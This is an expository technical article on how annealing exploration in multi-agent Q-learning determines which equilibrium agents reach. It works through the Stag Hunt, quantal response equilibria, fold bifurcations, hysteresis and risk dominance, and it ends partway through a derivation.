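# Path dependence and equilibrium selection when exploration is annealed in multi-agent learning

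## What are the learners doing, and what is there to select?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the study of agents, usually computer programs, that learn by trial and error at the same time, where each agent's reward depends on what the others do. Many such settings have several stable outcomes, or equilibria, which can give the agents very different rewards. Equilibrium selection is the problem of which equilibrium the agents end up in. The textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) lists it among the four main challenges of the field.

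Nearly every learning algorithm includes some exploration, meaning deliberate randomness in the choice of actions. Designers usually set it high at first and reduce it as learning goes on, which is called annealing, or cooling. For a single learner in a fixed environment, annealing mostly affects how quickly and reliably the learner finds the best action. With several learners, it can also affect which equilibrium they reach.

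### A game with two stable outcomes

In the simplest case, a game is a list of actions for each agent and a payoff to each agent for every combination of actions. In the Stag Hunt, a standard example, two hunters choose separately between stag, which they can only catch together, and hare, which either can catch alone. *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Leonardos and Piliouras, 2020) uses the following payoffs, with agent 1's payoff first in each cell.

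| | Agent 2 hunts stag | Agent 2 hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 hunts stag | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Agent 1 hunts hare | 2, 0 | 1.5, 1.5 |

An agent's strategy is the probability with which it takes each action. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no agent gains by deviating alone. Hunting stag together is an equilibrium because a hunter who switches to hare lowers their payoff from 3 to 2. Hunting hare together is another, since switching to stag lowers it from 1.5 to 0. This is a coordination game, meaning that agents do best by matching each other's actions.

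Suppose the other hunter hunts stag with probability $p$. Hunting stag then has an average payoff of $3p$, and hunting hare has an average payoff of $2p + 1.5(1-p) = 1.5 + 0.5p$. Stag is better only when $p$ is above 0.6. At exactly 0.6 the two actions have the same average payoff, which gives a third, mixed equilibrium in which both hunters choose stag with probability 0.6.

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed two ways of ranking the pure equilibria, and here the two disagree. The payoff-dominant equilibrium, which is stag, gives every agent at least as much as any other equilibrium and gives some agent more. The risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the two agents' losses from deviating alone. A hunter who deviates loses 1 at the stag equilibrium and 1.5 at the hare equilibrium, so the products are 1 and 2.25, and hare is risk-dominant. An easier test in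 a symmetric game is to compare how each action does against an opponent who chooses by flipping a coin. Stag averages 1.5 and hare averages 1.75. The threshold of 0.6 leads to the same conclusion because it is above one half, meaning that stag is worth choosing only if the other hunter is more likely than not to choose it too.

The collective payoff, or social welfare, is the sum of the agents' expected payoffs. It is 6 when both hunt stag and 3 when both hunt hare. If each hunter chose between stag and hare with equal probability, it would be 3.25, so the hare equilibrium is slightly worse for the pair than not learning.

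Both pure equilibria of the Stag Hunt survive small mistakes. If each hunter errs one time in ten, for example, stag is still the best reply to a partner who hunts stag nine times in ten. Refinements of Nash equilibrium based on small mistakes therefore rule out neither equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, interprets the vanishing mistakes in these refinements as an exploration schedule that anneals to zero. Small mistakes can separate the two equilibria only if they accumulate, as they do when random errors recur in a finite population over a very long time.

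The Stag Hunt is also a potential game, which means that whenever one agent switches actions alone, the change in its payoff equals the change in a single function shared by all agents, called the potential. (In a weighted potential game, the two changes are proportional, with a fixed positive factor for each agent. Leonardos and Piliouras show that every two-by-two coordination game is a weighted potential game.) In the Stag Hunt, the potential can be set to 1 at stag-stag, 1.5 at hare-hare and 0 at the two mismatches. Its maximum is at hare-hare, although stag-stag pays both agents twice as much. The potential reflects only the gains and losses from deviating alone, so it can rank outcomes differently from the collective payoff.

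### Q-learning and exploration

Q-learning is one of the oldest and simplest reinforcement learning methods. The agent keeps a number for each action, the Q-value, as an estimate of what that action is worth. In a game with no changing state, such as a Stag Hunt played over and over, the agent takes action $i$, receives reward $r_i$, and moves the estimate part of the way towards it:

$$Q_i(t+1) = Q_i(t) + \alpha\,[\,r_i(t) - Q_i(t)\,]$$

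The learning rate $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. Leonardos, Piliouras and Spendlove (2021) show in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition* that the Q-value amounts to a running record of past rewards in which older rewards count exponentially less.

The agent also needs a rule for turning Q-values into actions. Under epsilon-greedy exploration it picks an action at random with probability $\epsilon$ and otherwise takes the action with the highest Q-value. A random pick treats a near-miss and a hopeless action alike. Softmax exploration, also known as Boltzmann exploration, grades them. It chooses action $i$ with probability

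$$x_i = \frac{e^{Q_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{Q_j/T}}$$

where $T$ is the temperature, or exploration rate. With three actions valued at 1, 0.5 and 0, Garrido-Merchán calculates that the best one gets probability 0.506 at $T=1$ and 0.993 at $T=0.1$.

The usual argument for reducing exploration over time concerns a single learner. Without exploring, an agent may keep repeating whatever looked good first, but it must also stop exploring at times to use what it has found. The textbook section *13.5 Exploration and Exploitation* therefore recommends acting more randomly early and more greedily later. A convergence theorem also supports this advice. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning, converges to the optimal policy if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and its choices become greedy in the limit. Gradually reducing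 $\epsilon$ to zero is one way to meet both conditions.

That argument assumes a fixed environment. Kianercy and Galstyan (2011) point out in *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games* that the environment changes when it contains other learners. In the Stag Hunt, the value of stag is three times the probability that the other hunter also goes for stag, and this probability depends on how much the other hunter is exploring. While both explore heavily, each goes for stag about half the time, so an accurate estimate puts hare ahead, at 1.75 against 1.5. More sampling would not correct this, because the exploration meant to reveal the payoffs has itself changed them.

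### From value updates to a differential equation

Individual runs of Q-learning are noisy, so theorists mostly study an averaged, continuous-time version, smooth Q-learning. Kianercy and Galstyan derive it in a few steps. First they shrink the time between updates towards zero and replace each reward by its average, which turns the update into

$$\dot Q_i = \alpha\,(r_i - Q_i)$$

where the dot means rate of change over time. Next they differentiate the softmax formula, to see how the choice probabilities move when the Q-values move:

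$$\frac{\dot x_i}{x_i} = \frac{1}{T}\Big(\dot Q_i - \sum_j x_j \dot Q_j\Big)$$

Finally they substitute the first equation into the second. The Q-values drop out, because under softmax the difference between two of them is just $T$ times the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. After a change of time units, what remains is

$$\frac{\dot x_i}{x_i} = \Big[\,r_i - \sum_j x_j r_j\,\Big] \;-\; T\,\Big[\ln x_i - \sum_j x_j \ln x_j\Big]$$

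Each agent has its own copy of this equation and may have its own $T$. The copies are linked because $r_i$ is the expected payoff of action $i$ given the other agents' current strategies.

The first bracket is the payoff of action $i$ minus the agent's average payoff, so it shifts probability towards actions that do better than average. Biologists know this part as the replicator equation. The second bracket is positive for actions the agent takes often and negative for rare ones. Because it is subtracted, it pulls the strategy back towards uniform play, with a strength set by $T$. *Bifurcation Mechanism Design* (Yang, Piliouras and Basanta, 2018) interprets the two terms as exploitation and exploration, and shows that the second, acting alone, always increases the entropy of play, a standard measure of randomness.

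For the Stag Hunt, with $x$ and $y$ the probabilities that agents 1 and 2 hunt stag, agent 1's equation becomes

$$\dot x = x(1-x)\Big[(2.5\,y - 1.5) - T\ln\frac{x}{1-x}\Big]$$

If both hunters start with a 0.9 probability of playing stag, the payoff term is 0.75 in favour of stag. At $T=0.2$ the pull towards uniform play is only 0.44, so the probability of stag rises. At $T=0.5$ the pull is 1.10, which exceeds the payoff term, so the probability falls even though stag is still the better action at that moment.

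Notation varies between papers. Leonardos and Piliouras put a constant $\beta$ in front of the first bracket and $\alpha$ in front of the second. These constants affect where the agents come to rest only through their ratio, $T = \alpha/\beta$. *Asymptotic Extinction in Large Coordination Games* (2024) derives the same equation by letting $\alpha$ and $\beta$ shrink while their ratio stays fixed.

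The derivation makes two simplifying assumptions that matter when exploration is annealed. First, it assumes that an agent learns about all its actions at the same pace. In ordinary Q-learning, an agent updates only the action it has just taken, so its estimates for rarely used actions become outdated, which is most likely at low temperature. Kianercy and Galstyan mention scaling each update by how often the agent takes the action as a remedy. Second, the derivation assumes that the temperature $T$ is constant. If $T$ changes, differentiating the softmax produces an extra term proportional to the relative rate of that change. This term is negligible when cooling is slow compared with learning, but may not be when cooling is abrupt.

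### Where learning comes to rest

An interior point at which all the probabilities stop changing is a quantal response equilibrium, or QRE. Setting the right-hand side of the equation to zero for every agent $k$ and action $i$ gives

$$x_{ki} = \frac{\exp\big(r_{ki}(x_{-k})/T_k\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(r_{kj}(x_{-k})/T_k\big)}$$

where $x_{-k}$ stands for the strategies of everyone except $k$. Each agent plays the softmax response, at its own temperature, to what the others are doing. The idea is older than its use in machine learning. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, introduced it to describe players who choose better actions more often without always choosing the best one, and fitted it to data from experiments. They proved that a QRE always exists.

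Equivalently, as Yang and colleagues describe it, each agent maximises its expected payoff plus $T$ times the entropy of its own strategy. The entropy term is a bonus for randomness that is not part of any agent's payoff, and the collective payoff excludes it. Garrido-Merchán warns that a training curve that includes the bonus will drop as $T$ falls even when the policy has not got worse.

At very high temperature every exponent is close to zero, so the payoffs hardly matter and the only QRE is close to uniform play. As the temperature goes to zero, the softmax response becomes the best response, and McKelvey and Palfrey showed that the QRE approach Nash equilibria of the game, though not necessarily all of them. Solving the formula numerically for the Stag Hunt, with equal temperatures for both hunters, shows what happens in between.

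| Temperature | Probability of hunting stag at each QRE |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.2 | 0.0006, 0.65 and 0.993 |

At $T=0.2$ the Stag Hunt has three QRE, each near one of the three Nash equilibria, so a low temperature does not by itself determine the outcome. The small zero-sum game that Garrido-Merchán studies, in which either agent's gain is the other's loss, is easier because it has a single QRE at every temperature, which agents can track if they cool slowly. As the temperature falls, the first agent's QRE probability of playing its first action goes from 0.5 to 0.489 at $T=1$, 0.418 at $T=0.2$ and 0.401 at $T=0.01$, approaching the Nash value of 0.4.

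The agents eventually settle, at least while temperatures are constant and positive. For two-by-two games, Kianercy and Galstyan argued that exploration rules out permanent cycles and that play always converges to a rest point, and Yang and colleagues proved this formally. Leonardos and Piliouras prove convergence to the set of QRE for weighted potential games with any number of agents and actions. They add each agent's entropy, multiplied by that agent's temperature, to the potential function and show that the sum keeps rising until learning stops. The learners are in effect climbing a landscape whose shape depends on the temperatures. Leonardos and Piliouras plot this landscape for a random potential game, and it has several peaks without exploration but only one, near uniform play, when exploration is strong.

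### The schedule

A schedule specifies every agent's exploration rate over time. Leonardos and Piliouras work mainly with two schedules. In one, exploration starts high and falls linearly to zero. In the other, it starts low, peaks about halfway through, and then falls to zero. Because both end with no exploration, the agents finish at or near a Nash equilibrium, but the two schedules may lead to different equilibria. Leonardos and Piliouras call the process path dependent because a temporary rise in exploration can remove the QRE at which the agents were resting, and lowering exploration again need not bring them back to it. The selection problem is to determine which equilibrium a given game and schedule produce.

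Equilibrium selection can depend on how agents update their policies as well as on how they explore. *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (November 2026) studies agents that play a version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma and move only part of the way towards a new policy after each batch of experience. Designers usually adopt such partial updates for stability, but the paper finds that they also change which equilibrium the agents select. *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (2026) connects the way agents explore to whether competitive or collusive behaviour persists.

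## Why can the same final exploration rate give different equilibria?

At a low temperature, the Stag Hunt has two stable QRE, one near each pure Nash equilibrium, and hunters who settle near one stay there. Earlier exploration affects the outcome because it can move them from one to the other. When both hunters have the same temperature, the process is simple enough to calculate.

### Two branches of QRE

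It helps to describe a hunter's strategy by its log-odds, $z = \ln\frac{x}{1-x}$. This is 0 when the hunter flips a coin, 2.2 when the hunter chooses stag 90% of the time, and about 10 at 99.995%. For hunter 1, the smooth Q-learning equation becomes

$$\dot z_1 = (2.5\,y - 1.5) - T z_1$$

and hunter 2 has the same equation with $x$ in place of $y$. The two terms are again the payoff advantage of stag and the pull towards random play.

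Suppose hunter 1 is keener on stag than hunter 2. Then hunter 1 has the less reliable partner, so the payoff advantage of stag is smaller for hunter 1, and the pull towards random play is stronger. The difference between the hunters therefore shrinks, and at equal temperatures they always end up with the same probability $x$ of hunting stag. Setting the rate of change to zero gives

$$T = \frac{2.5\,(x - 0.6)}{\ln\frac{x}{1-x}}$$

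This gives the temperature at which any chosen $x$ is a QRE. Yang and colleagues analyse two-by-two games the same way. They calculate the temperatures from the state because there is no simple formula for calculating the state from the temperatures.

For $x$ between 0.5 and 0.6 the formula gives a negative temperature, so no QRE lie in that range, and the QRE on either side form two separate branches. A general theorem of Leonardos and Piliouras covers such gaps.

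The hare branch is the principal branch. It starts at uniform play when the temperature is very high and continuously approaches $x = 0$ as the temperature falls to zero.

The other branch exists only at temperatures up to about 0.363. Along it, the temperature rises from zero at $x = 0.6$ to this maximum at $x \approx 0.824$, then falls back to zero at $x = 1$. So at every temperature below the maximum there are two QRE on this side of the gap. The upper one is stable. The lower one is unstable and acts as a threshold, so hunters above it move towards stag and hunters below it move towards hare.

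| Temperature | Stable, near hare | Unstable threshold | Stable, near stag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0000003 | 0.620 | 0.99995 |
| 0.2 | 0.0006 | 0.649 | 0.993 |
| 0.3 | 0.007 | 0.704 | 0.948 |
| 0.35 | 0.015 | 0.766 | 0.883 |
| 0.5 | 0.064 | none | none |

The point where the stable and unstable QRE meet and vanish is a fold, or saddle-node bifurcation. It comes from feedback between the hunters. If one becomes slightly less likely to choose stag, stag becomes less attractive to the other, who then also chooses it less. This feedback is weak near $x = 1$, where a small drop in log-odds barely changes a hunter's behaviour, but the same drop has a much larger effect closer to $x = 0.5$.

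The strength of this feedback is $2.5\,x(1-x)$, and exploration damps it at a rate equal to the temperature. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that a rest point is stable only if exploration damps small deviations faster than the payoffs amplify them. At the stag QRE, the feedback is about 0.0001 when the temperature is 0.1, and 0.26 when it is 0.35. At the fold, the feedback and the temperature are both 0.363. Kianercy and Galstyan find the fold graphically, as the temperature at which the payoff-advantage line is tangent to the log-odds curve.

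Above the fold only the hare QRE remains, so 0.363 is the critical temperature for this game. Temperature is in units of payoff, so doubling every payoff would double the critical temperature. The critical temperature also depends on how risky stag is. If stag were worth choosing whenever the other hunter chose it more than 50% of the time, rather than 60%, both stable QRE would exist up to a temperature of 0.625, according to Kianercy and Galstyan's formulas.

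Critical temperatures also appear in games with many actions. In the simulations in *Asymptotic Extinction in Large Coordination Games*, Q-learning converges to a single rest point when exploration is above a critical rate, which rises with the number of players.

### Heating and cooling the Stag Hunt

Suppose both hunters start at the stag QRE for a temperature of 0.1, and the temperature then rises slowly enough for their play to follow the QRE as it moves. The probability of stag falls to 0.993 at a temperature of 0.2, 0.948 at 0.3 and 0.883 at 0.35. Up to this point, lowering the temperature would reverse the change by taking the hunters back along the same branch.

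Just above a temperature of 0.363, the stag QRE no longer exists, and the probability of stag falls to about 0.02, near the only remaining QRE. Further heating raises it slightly, to 0.064 at a temperature of 0.5, because exploration also makes hare hunters more random. When the temperature comes down again, play follows the hare branch, and the probability of stag drops to 0.007 at 0.3 and to practically zero at 0.1. The hunters now almost always hunt hare at the same temperature where they almost always hunted stag before the heating.

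At low temperature, the landscape that Leonardos and Piliouras describe has a peak near stag and a higher one near hare, with a valley between them. Learning only moves uphill, and the smooth equation has no random shocks that could push the hunters across the valley. They leave the stag peak only because heating merges it with the valley, leaving a slope up to hare.

This is hysteresis, in which a parameter returns to its old value but the system does not return to its old state. In many systems, pushing the parameter far enough the other way restores the old state, which completes a loop. *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics of Network Vaccination and Hysteresis* (2025) finds such a loop in a Q-learning model of people deciding whether to get vaccinated as the cost of vaccination rises and falls. As the temperature increases, the loop first widens, then shrinks and disappears.

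The Stag Hunt has no such way back through exploration. If both hunters choose stag less than half the time, stag is the worse action for each, and exploration pulls them only toward one half. Neither can therefore come to choose stag more than half the time under any later exploration schedule, fast or slow. Returning to stag would require something else, such as a change in payoffs.

Moving to a different equilibrium can also improve the outcome. Yang and colleagues give an example in which two agents start near the worse of two pure equilibria, with the first agent choosing its first action only 5% of the time. They raise only that agent's temperature from 1 to 5, where a single QRE remains, and then lower it back to 1. The agent then chooses its first action 99.7% of the time, and the pair is near the better equilibrium. Whether raising the temperature helps or harms depends on which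 equilibrium the surviving branch leads to.

Leonardos and Piliouras simulated the Stag Hunt with learners that keep Q-values and choose actions by softmax. Exploration followed their one-cycle schedule, rising before it fell to zero. The agents began near the stag equilibrium. Once exploration passed the fold, their play dropped towards hare and stayed there when exploration returned to zero.

In further runs, Leonardos and Piliouras gave each agent either this schedule or the steadily falling one, in every combination. All the runs they report ended at hare, wherever the agents had started. Each run had 20,000 strategy updates, with 1,000 Q-value updates per strategy update. The simulation used the average effect of those Q-value updates instead of individual random draws, so it confirms the mechanism but doesn't test how sampling noise affects it.

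The result also depends on exploration going high enough. In one proof, Leonardos and Piliouras use the fact that each starting point near stag has exploration thresholds, and that agents remain near stag if their exploration stays below them throughout. For settled hunters with equal temperatures, the threshold is the critical temperature of 0.363.

In *Hysteresis effects of changing the parameters of noncooperative games*, Wolpert, Harré and colleagues (2012) studied the same kind of drop in the Battle of the Sexes, a coordination game in which each player prefers a different equilibrium. They plotted the QRE as a folded surface over the two players' levels of rationality (the inverse of temperature). A player who gradually becomes less rational moves along the surface until it ends, and then their payoff suddenly falls.

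In an earlier version of the paper, *Hysteresis effects of changing parameters of noncooperative games* (2010), Wolpert, Harré and colleagues warn that a small outside disturbance can push players over such an edge, and that slowly restoring their old level of rationality would not bring them back to the part of the surface they came from. They suggest that a society may do well to keep away from these edges even if this somewhat lowers total payoff. However, they derive the surface without a model of learning, and they note that in many learning models the fold where one of their example paths begins is unstable. A QRE surface therefore shows where play could settle, but predicting which path the players take requires an equation for how they learn.

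Folds also occur when the agents' actions change their environment. Geng and colleagues analyse a Prisoner's Dilemma in which any defection degrades the environment, and neither agent earns anything until it recovers. The agents are actor-critic learners, which keep a strategy and separate value estimates. When the agents care enough about the future and explore only a little, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both stable, and about half of the starting strategies lead to cooperation. With more exploration, the defection branch meets an unstable branch and disappears, and every starting strategy inside the range leads to cooperation. Even more exploration weakens cooperation.

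Geng and colleagues hold exploration constant in each run, but their branches imply that agents who started at the intermediate level and slowly reduced exploration would remain cooperative, even at a level where defection had become stable again.

### How long exploration has to stay high

Exceeding the critical temperature does not immediately move the hunters to a different equilibrium. Suppose they are at the stag QRE for a temperature of 0.1 and the temperature suddenly rises to 0.5. No stag QRE exists any more, but the hunters' log-odds are still about 10 and take time to fall. If the temperature then drops suddenly back to 0.1, they return to the stag QRE only if their probability of choosing stag is still above 0.620, the unstable threshold at that temperature.

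Integrating the equation shows that the probability of stag takes about 14 time units to fall to the threshold of 0.62. (In one time unit, a payoff advantage of 1, acting alone, adds 1 to the log-odds.) The first 6 units bring the probability down to 0.88, and the next 8 bring it to 0.62. Play moves slowly in the second stretch because the payoff advantage and the pull of exploration nearly cancel. After a pulse of 10 units, the probability of stag is about 0.77, and the hunters return to stag once the temperature drops. After a pulse of 20 units, it is about 0.24, and they go on to hare.

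A higher peak needs less time.

| Temperature during the pulse | Shortest pulse that moves the hunters to hare |
|---|---|
| 0.35 | no pulse is long enough |
| 0.4 | 33 time units |
| 0.5 | 14 time units |
| 1 | 4 time units |

Climate scientists are interested in the same trade-off between height and duration because they worry that warming might exceed a tipping point for a while and then recede. *Inverse-square law between time and amplitude for crossing tipping thresholds* (2017) analyses slow changes that go only slightly past a fold. It shows that the system avoids tipping only if the size of the overshoot times the square of its duration stays below a fixed limit. Going four times as far past the fold therefore halves the time available.

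Enache, Kozak and colleagues (2024), in *Constraining safe and unsafe overshoots in saddle-node bifurcations*, extended this to large overshoots. Near a fold, they write the dynamics as $\dot u = k u^2 + r$, where $u$ is the state, $k$ is a positive constant and $r$ is the distance past the fold. When $r$ is negative there is one stable and one unstable rest point, and when it is positive there is none. For a parameter that jumps from $-R_d$ to $R$ and later jumps back, they solve the equation exactly. The longest safe duration $t_e$ satisfies

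$$\sqrt{kR_d}\;t_e = \frac{2}{\sqrt H}\arctan\frac{1}{\sqrt H}, \qquad H = \frac{R}{R_d}$$

When the overshoot is shallow compared with the starting distance from the fold, $H$ is small and the safe duration is inversely proportional to the square root of the overshoot, as in the earlier law. When $H$ is large, the safe duration is inversely proportional to the overshoot itself, so the earlier law overstates how long a large overshoot can safely last.

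The pulses in the Stag Hunt fall between these two limits. Raising the temperature from 0.4 to 0.5 multiplies the overshoot by 3.7 and divides the required time by 2.3. Raising it from 0.5 to 1 multiplies the overshoot by 4.6 and divides the time by 3.4. The formula is only a guide here because the hunters start far from the fold, where the simple equation is inaccurate.

A related result of Geng and colleagues explains why the hunters keep choosing stag for a time. A past preference, measured in log-odds, decays exponentially with a memory time equal to the inverse of the exploration rate, which is 10 time units at a temperature of 0.1 and 2 at 0.5. If stag and hare had the same payoff, log-odds of 10 would fall to the threshold in about 6 time units at a temperature of 0.5. The fall takes 14 because stag has a higher payoff than hare as long as both hunters mostly choose it, and this keeps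 renewing the preference.

The smooth equation and a program that stores Q-values also respond differently to sudden temperature changes. The equation assumes a constant temperature, so in the calculation above the strategy starts to drift only after the jump, whereas a softmax learner changes its behaviour immediately. At the stag QRE for a temperature of 0.1, the learner's Q-value for stag is about 1 higher than its Q-value for hare. When the temperature jumps to 0.5, the same Q-values give stag a probability of 0.88 instead of 0.99995.

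The Q-values change more slowly, and they determine what happens after cooling. For the hunters to end up at hare, the difference between the two Q-values must fall from 1 to below about 0.05. If both Q-values are updated at every step, this takes about 4.7 divided by the learning rate, or roughly 470 updates at a learning rate of 0.01. By then each hunter chooses stag only about 52% of the time, so hunters whose choices look almost random can still return to stag if exploration stops soon enough. The required time differs from that in the smooth equation, but in both cases a short burst of exploration doesn't change the final equilibrium.

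### What determines the outcome

The outcome in the Stag Hunt depends on the hunters' starting strategies, how high the temperature goes, and how quickly it changes relative to how quickly they learn. In all the runs below, the two hunters start with the same strategy, and the temperature changes suddenly and ends at 0.1.

| Initial probability of stag | Temperature before the final 0.1 | Final equilibrium |
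|---|---|---|
| 0.99995 | 0.35, for any length of time | stag |
| 0.99995 | 0.5, for 10 time units | stag |
| 0.99995 | 0.5, for 20 time units | hare |
| 0.68 | 0.1 throughout | stag |
| 0.68 | 0.3, for 10 time units | hare |
| 0.5 | any temperature, for any length of time | hare |

Keeping the temperature below the critical value keeps hunters near stag only if they have already settled there, as the two runs that start at 0.68 show. At a temperature of 0.1, the threshold is 0.620, so hunters at 0.68 are on the stag side. At 0.3, the threshold is 0.704, so the same hunters are on the hare side, even though a stable stag QRE still exists. Moderate exploration can therefore decide the outcome early in training, when the agents have only a weak preference, but make no difference later.

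The speed of cooling matters for the same reason. Suppose a pulse ends with each hunter choosing stag with probability 0.65. If the temperature drops straight to 0.1, they return to stag. If it stays at 0.3 for long enough on the way down, they switch to hare. Once both probabilities are below one half, the hunters won't return to stag at any cooling speed.

Whether a schedule is slow enough depends on how quickly play returns to its QRE after a small disturbance. At the stag QRE, this takes about 10 time units when the temperature is 0.1 and about 23 when it is 0.36, and the time grows without limit as the temperature approaches the fold. A schedule that is slow enough for play to keep up at low temperatures may therefore be too fast near the fold. Play then lags behind, so raising the temperature slightly above 0.363 for a short time may not cause a switch.

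The process is path dependent, but past exploration affects later behavior only through the agents' current state. In the smooth equation, the current strategies and the future temperatures determine what happens next. If two pairs of hunters all choose stag 70% of the time, both pairs will behave identically under the same future temperature schedule, even if one pair came down from 99% and the other came up from 63%.

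The final temperature only narrows the outcome to the stable QRE that exist at that temperature. Predicting which of them the agents reach requires knowing their current state and the rest of the schedule. For softmax Q-learners, the state is the Q-values, not the choice probabilities, because a large difference between Q-values at a high temperature and a small difference at a low temperature can produce the same probabilities but respond differently to cooling. When the learners sample their actions at random, the state and the schedule determine only the probability of each outcome.

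## Where does slow cooling from high exploration lead?

The usual schedule starts with so much exploration that only one QRE exists, then reduces exploration gradually and equally for every agent. In two-by-two games and potential games, where smooth Q-learning always converges, this schedule removes the influence of the starting point. Agents who begin near stag and agents who begin near hare move to the same QRE while the temperature is high. If they stay there long enough, both groups respond to the cooling in the same way.

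From then on, play follows the principal branch for as long as that branch continues towards lower temperatures and stays stable. In the Stag Hunt, the branch leads to the hare equilibrium. In other games, the outcome depends on which Nash equilibrium lies at the end of the branch.

### One path to one equilibrium

McKelvey and Palfrey proved that in almost every game the principal branch ends at a single Nash equilibrium, called the limiting logit equilibrium ("logit" is economists' name for softmax). *Evolutionary games and equilibrium selection* (Zhang, 2012) extends the result to other kinds of noise, and the proof shows why there is only one path.

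At a high enough temperature, a game can have only one QRE. If one agent changes strategy, the other agents' expected payoffs change by a limited amount, and softmax divides that amount by the temperature. The agents' responses therefore change less than the strategies they respond to. If there were two different QRE, the responses to them would be closer together than the QRE themselves, which is impossible because each QRE is its own response.

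In almost every game, the QRE across all temperatures form smooth curves that never cross or fork. The curve that starts at uniform play cannot stop at a positive temperature or return to very high temperatures, where there is only one QRE. It must therefore continue to zero temperature, where it reaches a Nash equilibrium. Every other curve joins two Nash equilibria and so has at least one fold, as Bland and Turocy (2024) explain in *Quantal response equilibrium as a structural model for estimation*. In the Stag Hunt, the other curve joins the stag equilibrium to the mixed equilibrium.

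Some of the exceptions to "almost every game" are ordinary games. Zhang describes one in which two agents each earn 1 if they choose different actions and 0 if they choose the same one. Flipping a coin is a QRE of this game at every temperature. Below a temperature of 0.5, two more QRE split off from it, and the three lead to the game's three Nash equilibria as the temperature falls to zero. The same happens when two drivers choose which side of the road to use and neither side has an advantage. In such games, the equilibrium the agents reach depends on small asymmetries in their payoffs or experience, because cooling alone does not select one.

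Even in a typical game, the principal branch can have turning points, where following it requires raising the temperature for a while before lowering it again. *A dynamic homotopy interpretation of the logistic quantal response equilibrium correspondence* (Turocy, 2005) shows how to trace branches numerically. A computer program can follow the branch through a turning point because it moves along the curve and treats the temperature as one more unknown. Agents on a fixed cooling schedule can't raise the temperature, so when their QRE disappears at a turning point, they move to some other state and may not end at the limiting logit equilibrium.

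### When the risk-dominant equilibrium wins

For two-by-two coordination games, Leonardos and Piliouras show where QRE can lie. Let $x$ and $y$ be the probabilities that agents 1 and 2 choose their first action, and let $x_{mix}$ and $y_{mix}$ be these probabilities in the mixed Nash equilibrium. Every QRE satisfies

$$T_1\ln\frac{x}{1-x} = A\,(y-y_{mix}), \qquad T_2\ln\frac{y}{1-y} = B\,(x-x_{mix})$$

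where $A$ is the sum of agent 1's losses from deviating at the two pure equilibria, and $B$ is the same sum for agent 2. Both are positive in a coordination game.

Only the signs of the two sides matter here. The logarithm is positive when its probability is above one half, so agent 1 chooses the first action more than half the time exactly when $y$ is above $y_{mix}$, and agent 2 does so exactly when $x$ is above $x_{mix}$.

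Suppose that $x_{mix}$ and $y_{mix}$ both exceed one half. If $x$ is above one half, then $y$ is above $y_{mix}$ and therefore above one half, so $x$ is above $x_{mix}$. If $x$ is below one half, $y$ must be too, because otherwise $x$ would exceed $x_{mix}$. Every QRE therefore has either both probabilities above their mixed-equilibrium values or both below one half. This argument does not depend on the temperatures, so the gap between the two regions exists for all $T_1$ and $T_2$.

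The principal branch lies in the lower region, where both agents favour their second action. The only Nash equilibrium in this region is the second one, in which both agents always choose that action. The softmax response curves upwards here, so the region contains exactly one QRE at each pair of temperatures and the branch has no turning points. Slow cooling therefore always leads to the second equilibrium.

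The second equilibrium is risk-dominant when $y_{mix}$ and $x_{mix}$ are both above one half. Agent 1 loses more by deviating from the second equilibrium than from the first when $y_{mix}$ is above one half, and the same is true of agent 2 when $x_{mix}$ is. The product of their losses is therefore larger at the second equilibrium.

The theorem does not depend on which equilibrium pays more. Leonardos and Piliouras compare the Stag Hunt with a game they call Pareto Coordination, in which matching on the first action pays 1 to each agent, matching on the second pays 1.5 and 1.8, and a mismatch pays nothing. Its mixed equilibrium has $x_{mix} = 0.64$ and $y_{mix} = 0.6$, so cooling leads to the second equilibrium, just as it leads to hare in the Stag Hunt. In Pareto Coordination, the second equilibrium is also better for both agents.

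Leonardos and Piliouras describe games with a split QRE set as those in which the agents' interests are aligned, meaning that both earn more at the same equilibrium. But the theorem's condition is about losses from deviating, which the payoffs at the equilibria do not determine. Two agents can both earn more at the first equilibrium while only one of them loses more by deviating from the second than from the first.

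### When risk dominance fails

The sign argument determines the outcome only when both agents lose more by deviating from the same equilibrium. When each loses more by deviating from a different one, as in the Battle of the Sexes, there is a middle region of QRE between the other two. In these games, the principal branch need not lead to the risk-dominant equilibrium, as Zhang and Hofbauer (2016) show in *Quantal response methods for equilibrium selection in 2×2 coordination games*. Turocy had claimed that it does, but according to Zhang's thesis, the proof assumed that this equilibrium was the less risky one for each agent separately, which is a stronger condition than risk dominance.

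Slow cooling can lead to an equilibrium that is not risk-dominant. Suppose that the payoffs to agents 1 and 2 are 10 and 2 if both choose action A, 5 each if both choose action B, and zero if their actions differ. The product of the agents' losses from deviating is 20 at A and 25 at B, so B is risk-dominant. Solving the QRE equations at equal temperatures gives the following path.

| Temperature | Agent 1 chooses A | Agent 2 chooses A |
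|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| 2.5 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 0.9997 | 0.88 |

At high temperature, each agent slightly favors the action that does better against an opponent choosing at random, which is A for agent 1 and B for agent 2. The payoff difference between the actions is larger for agent 1, so agent 1 chooses less randomly than agent 2 at the same temperature. As the temperature falls, agent 1 commits to A while agent 2 is still choosing almost at random. Once agent 1 chooses A with probability above 5/7, A is also the better action for agent 2, and both agents end up choosing A.

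Zhang derives a simple rule for such cases. Let $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ be the agents' losses from deviating at A, and $m_1$ and $m_2$ their losses at B. The principal branch leads to A if

$$\sqrt{\ell_1}+\sqrt{\ell_2} > \sqrt{m_1}+\sqrt{m_2}$$

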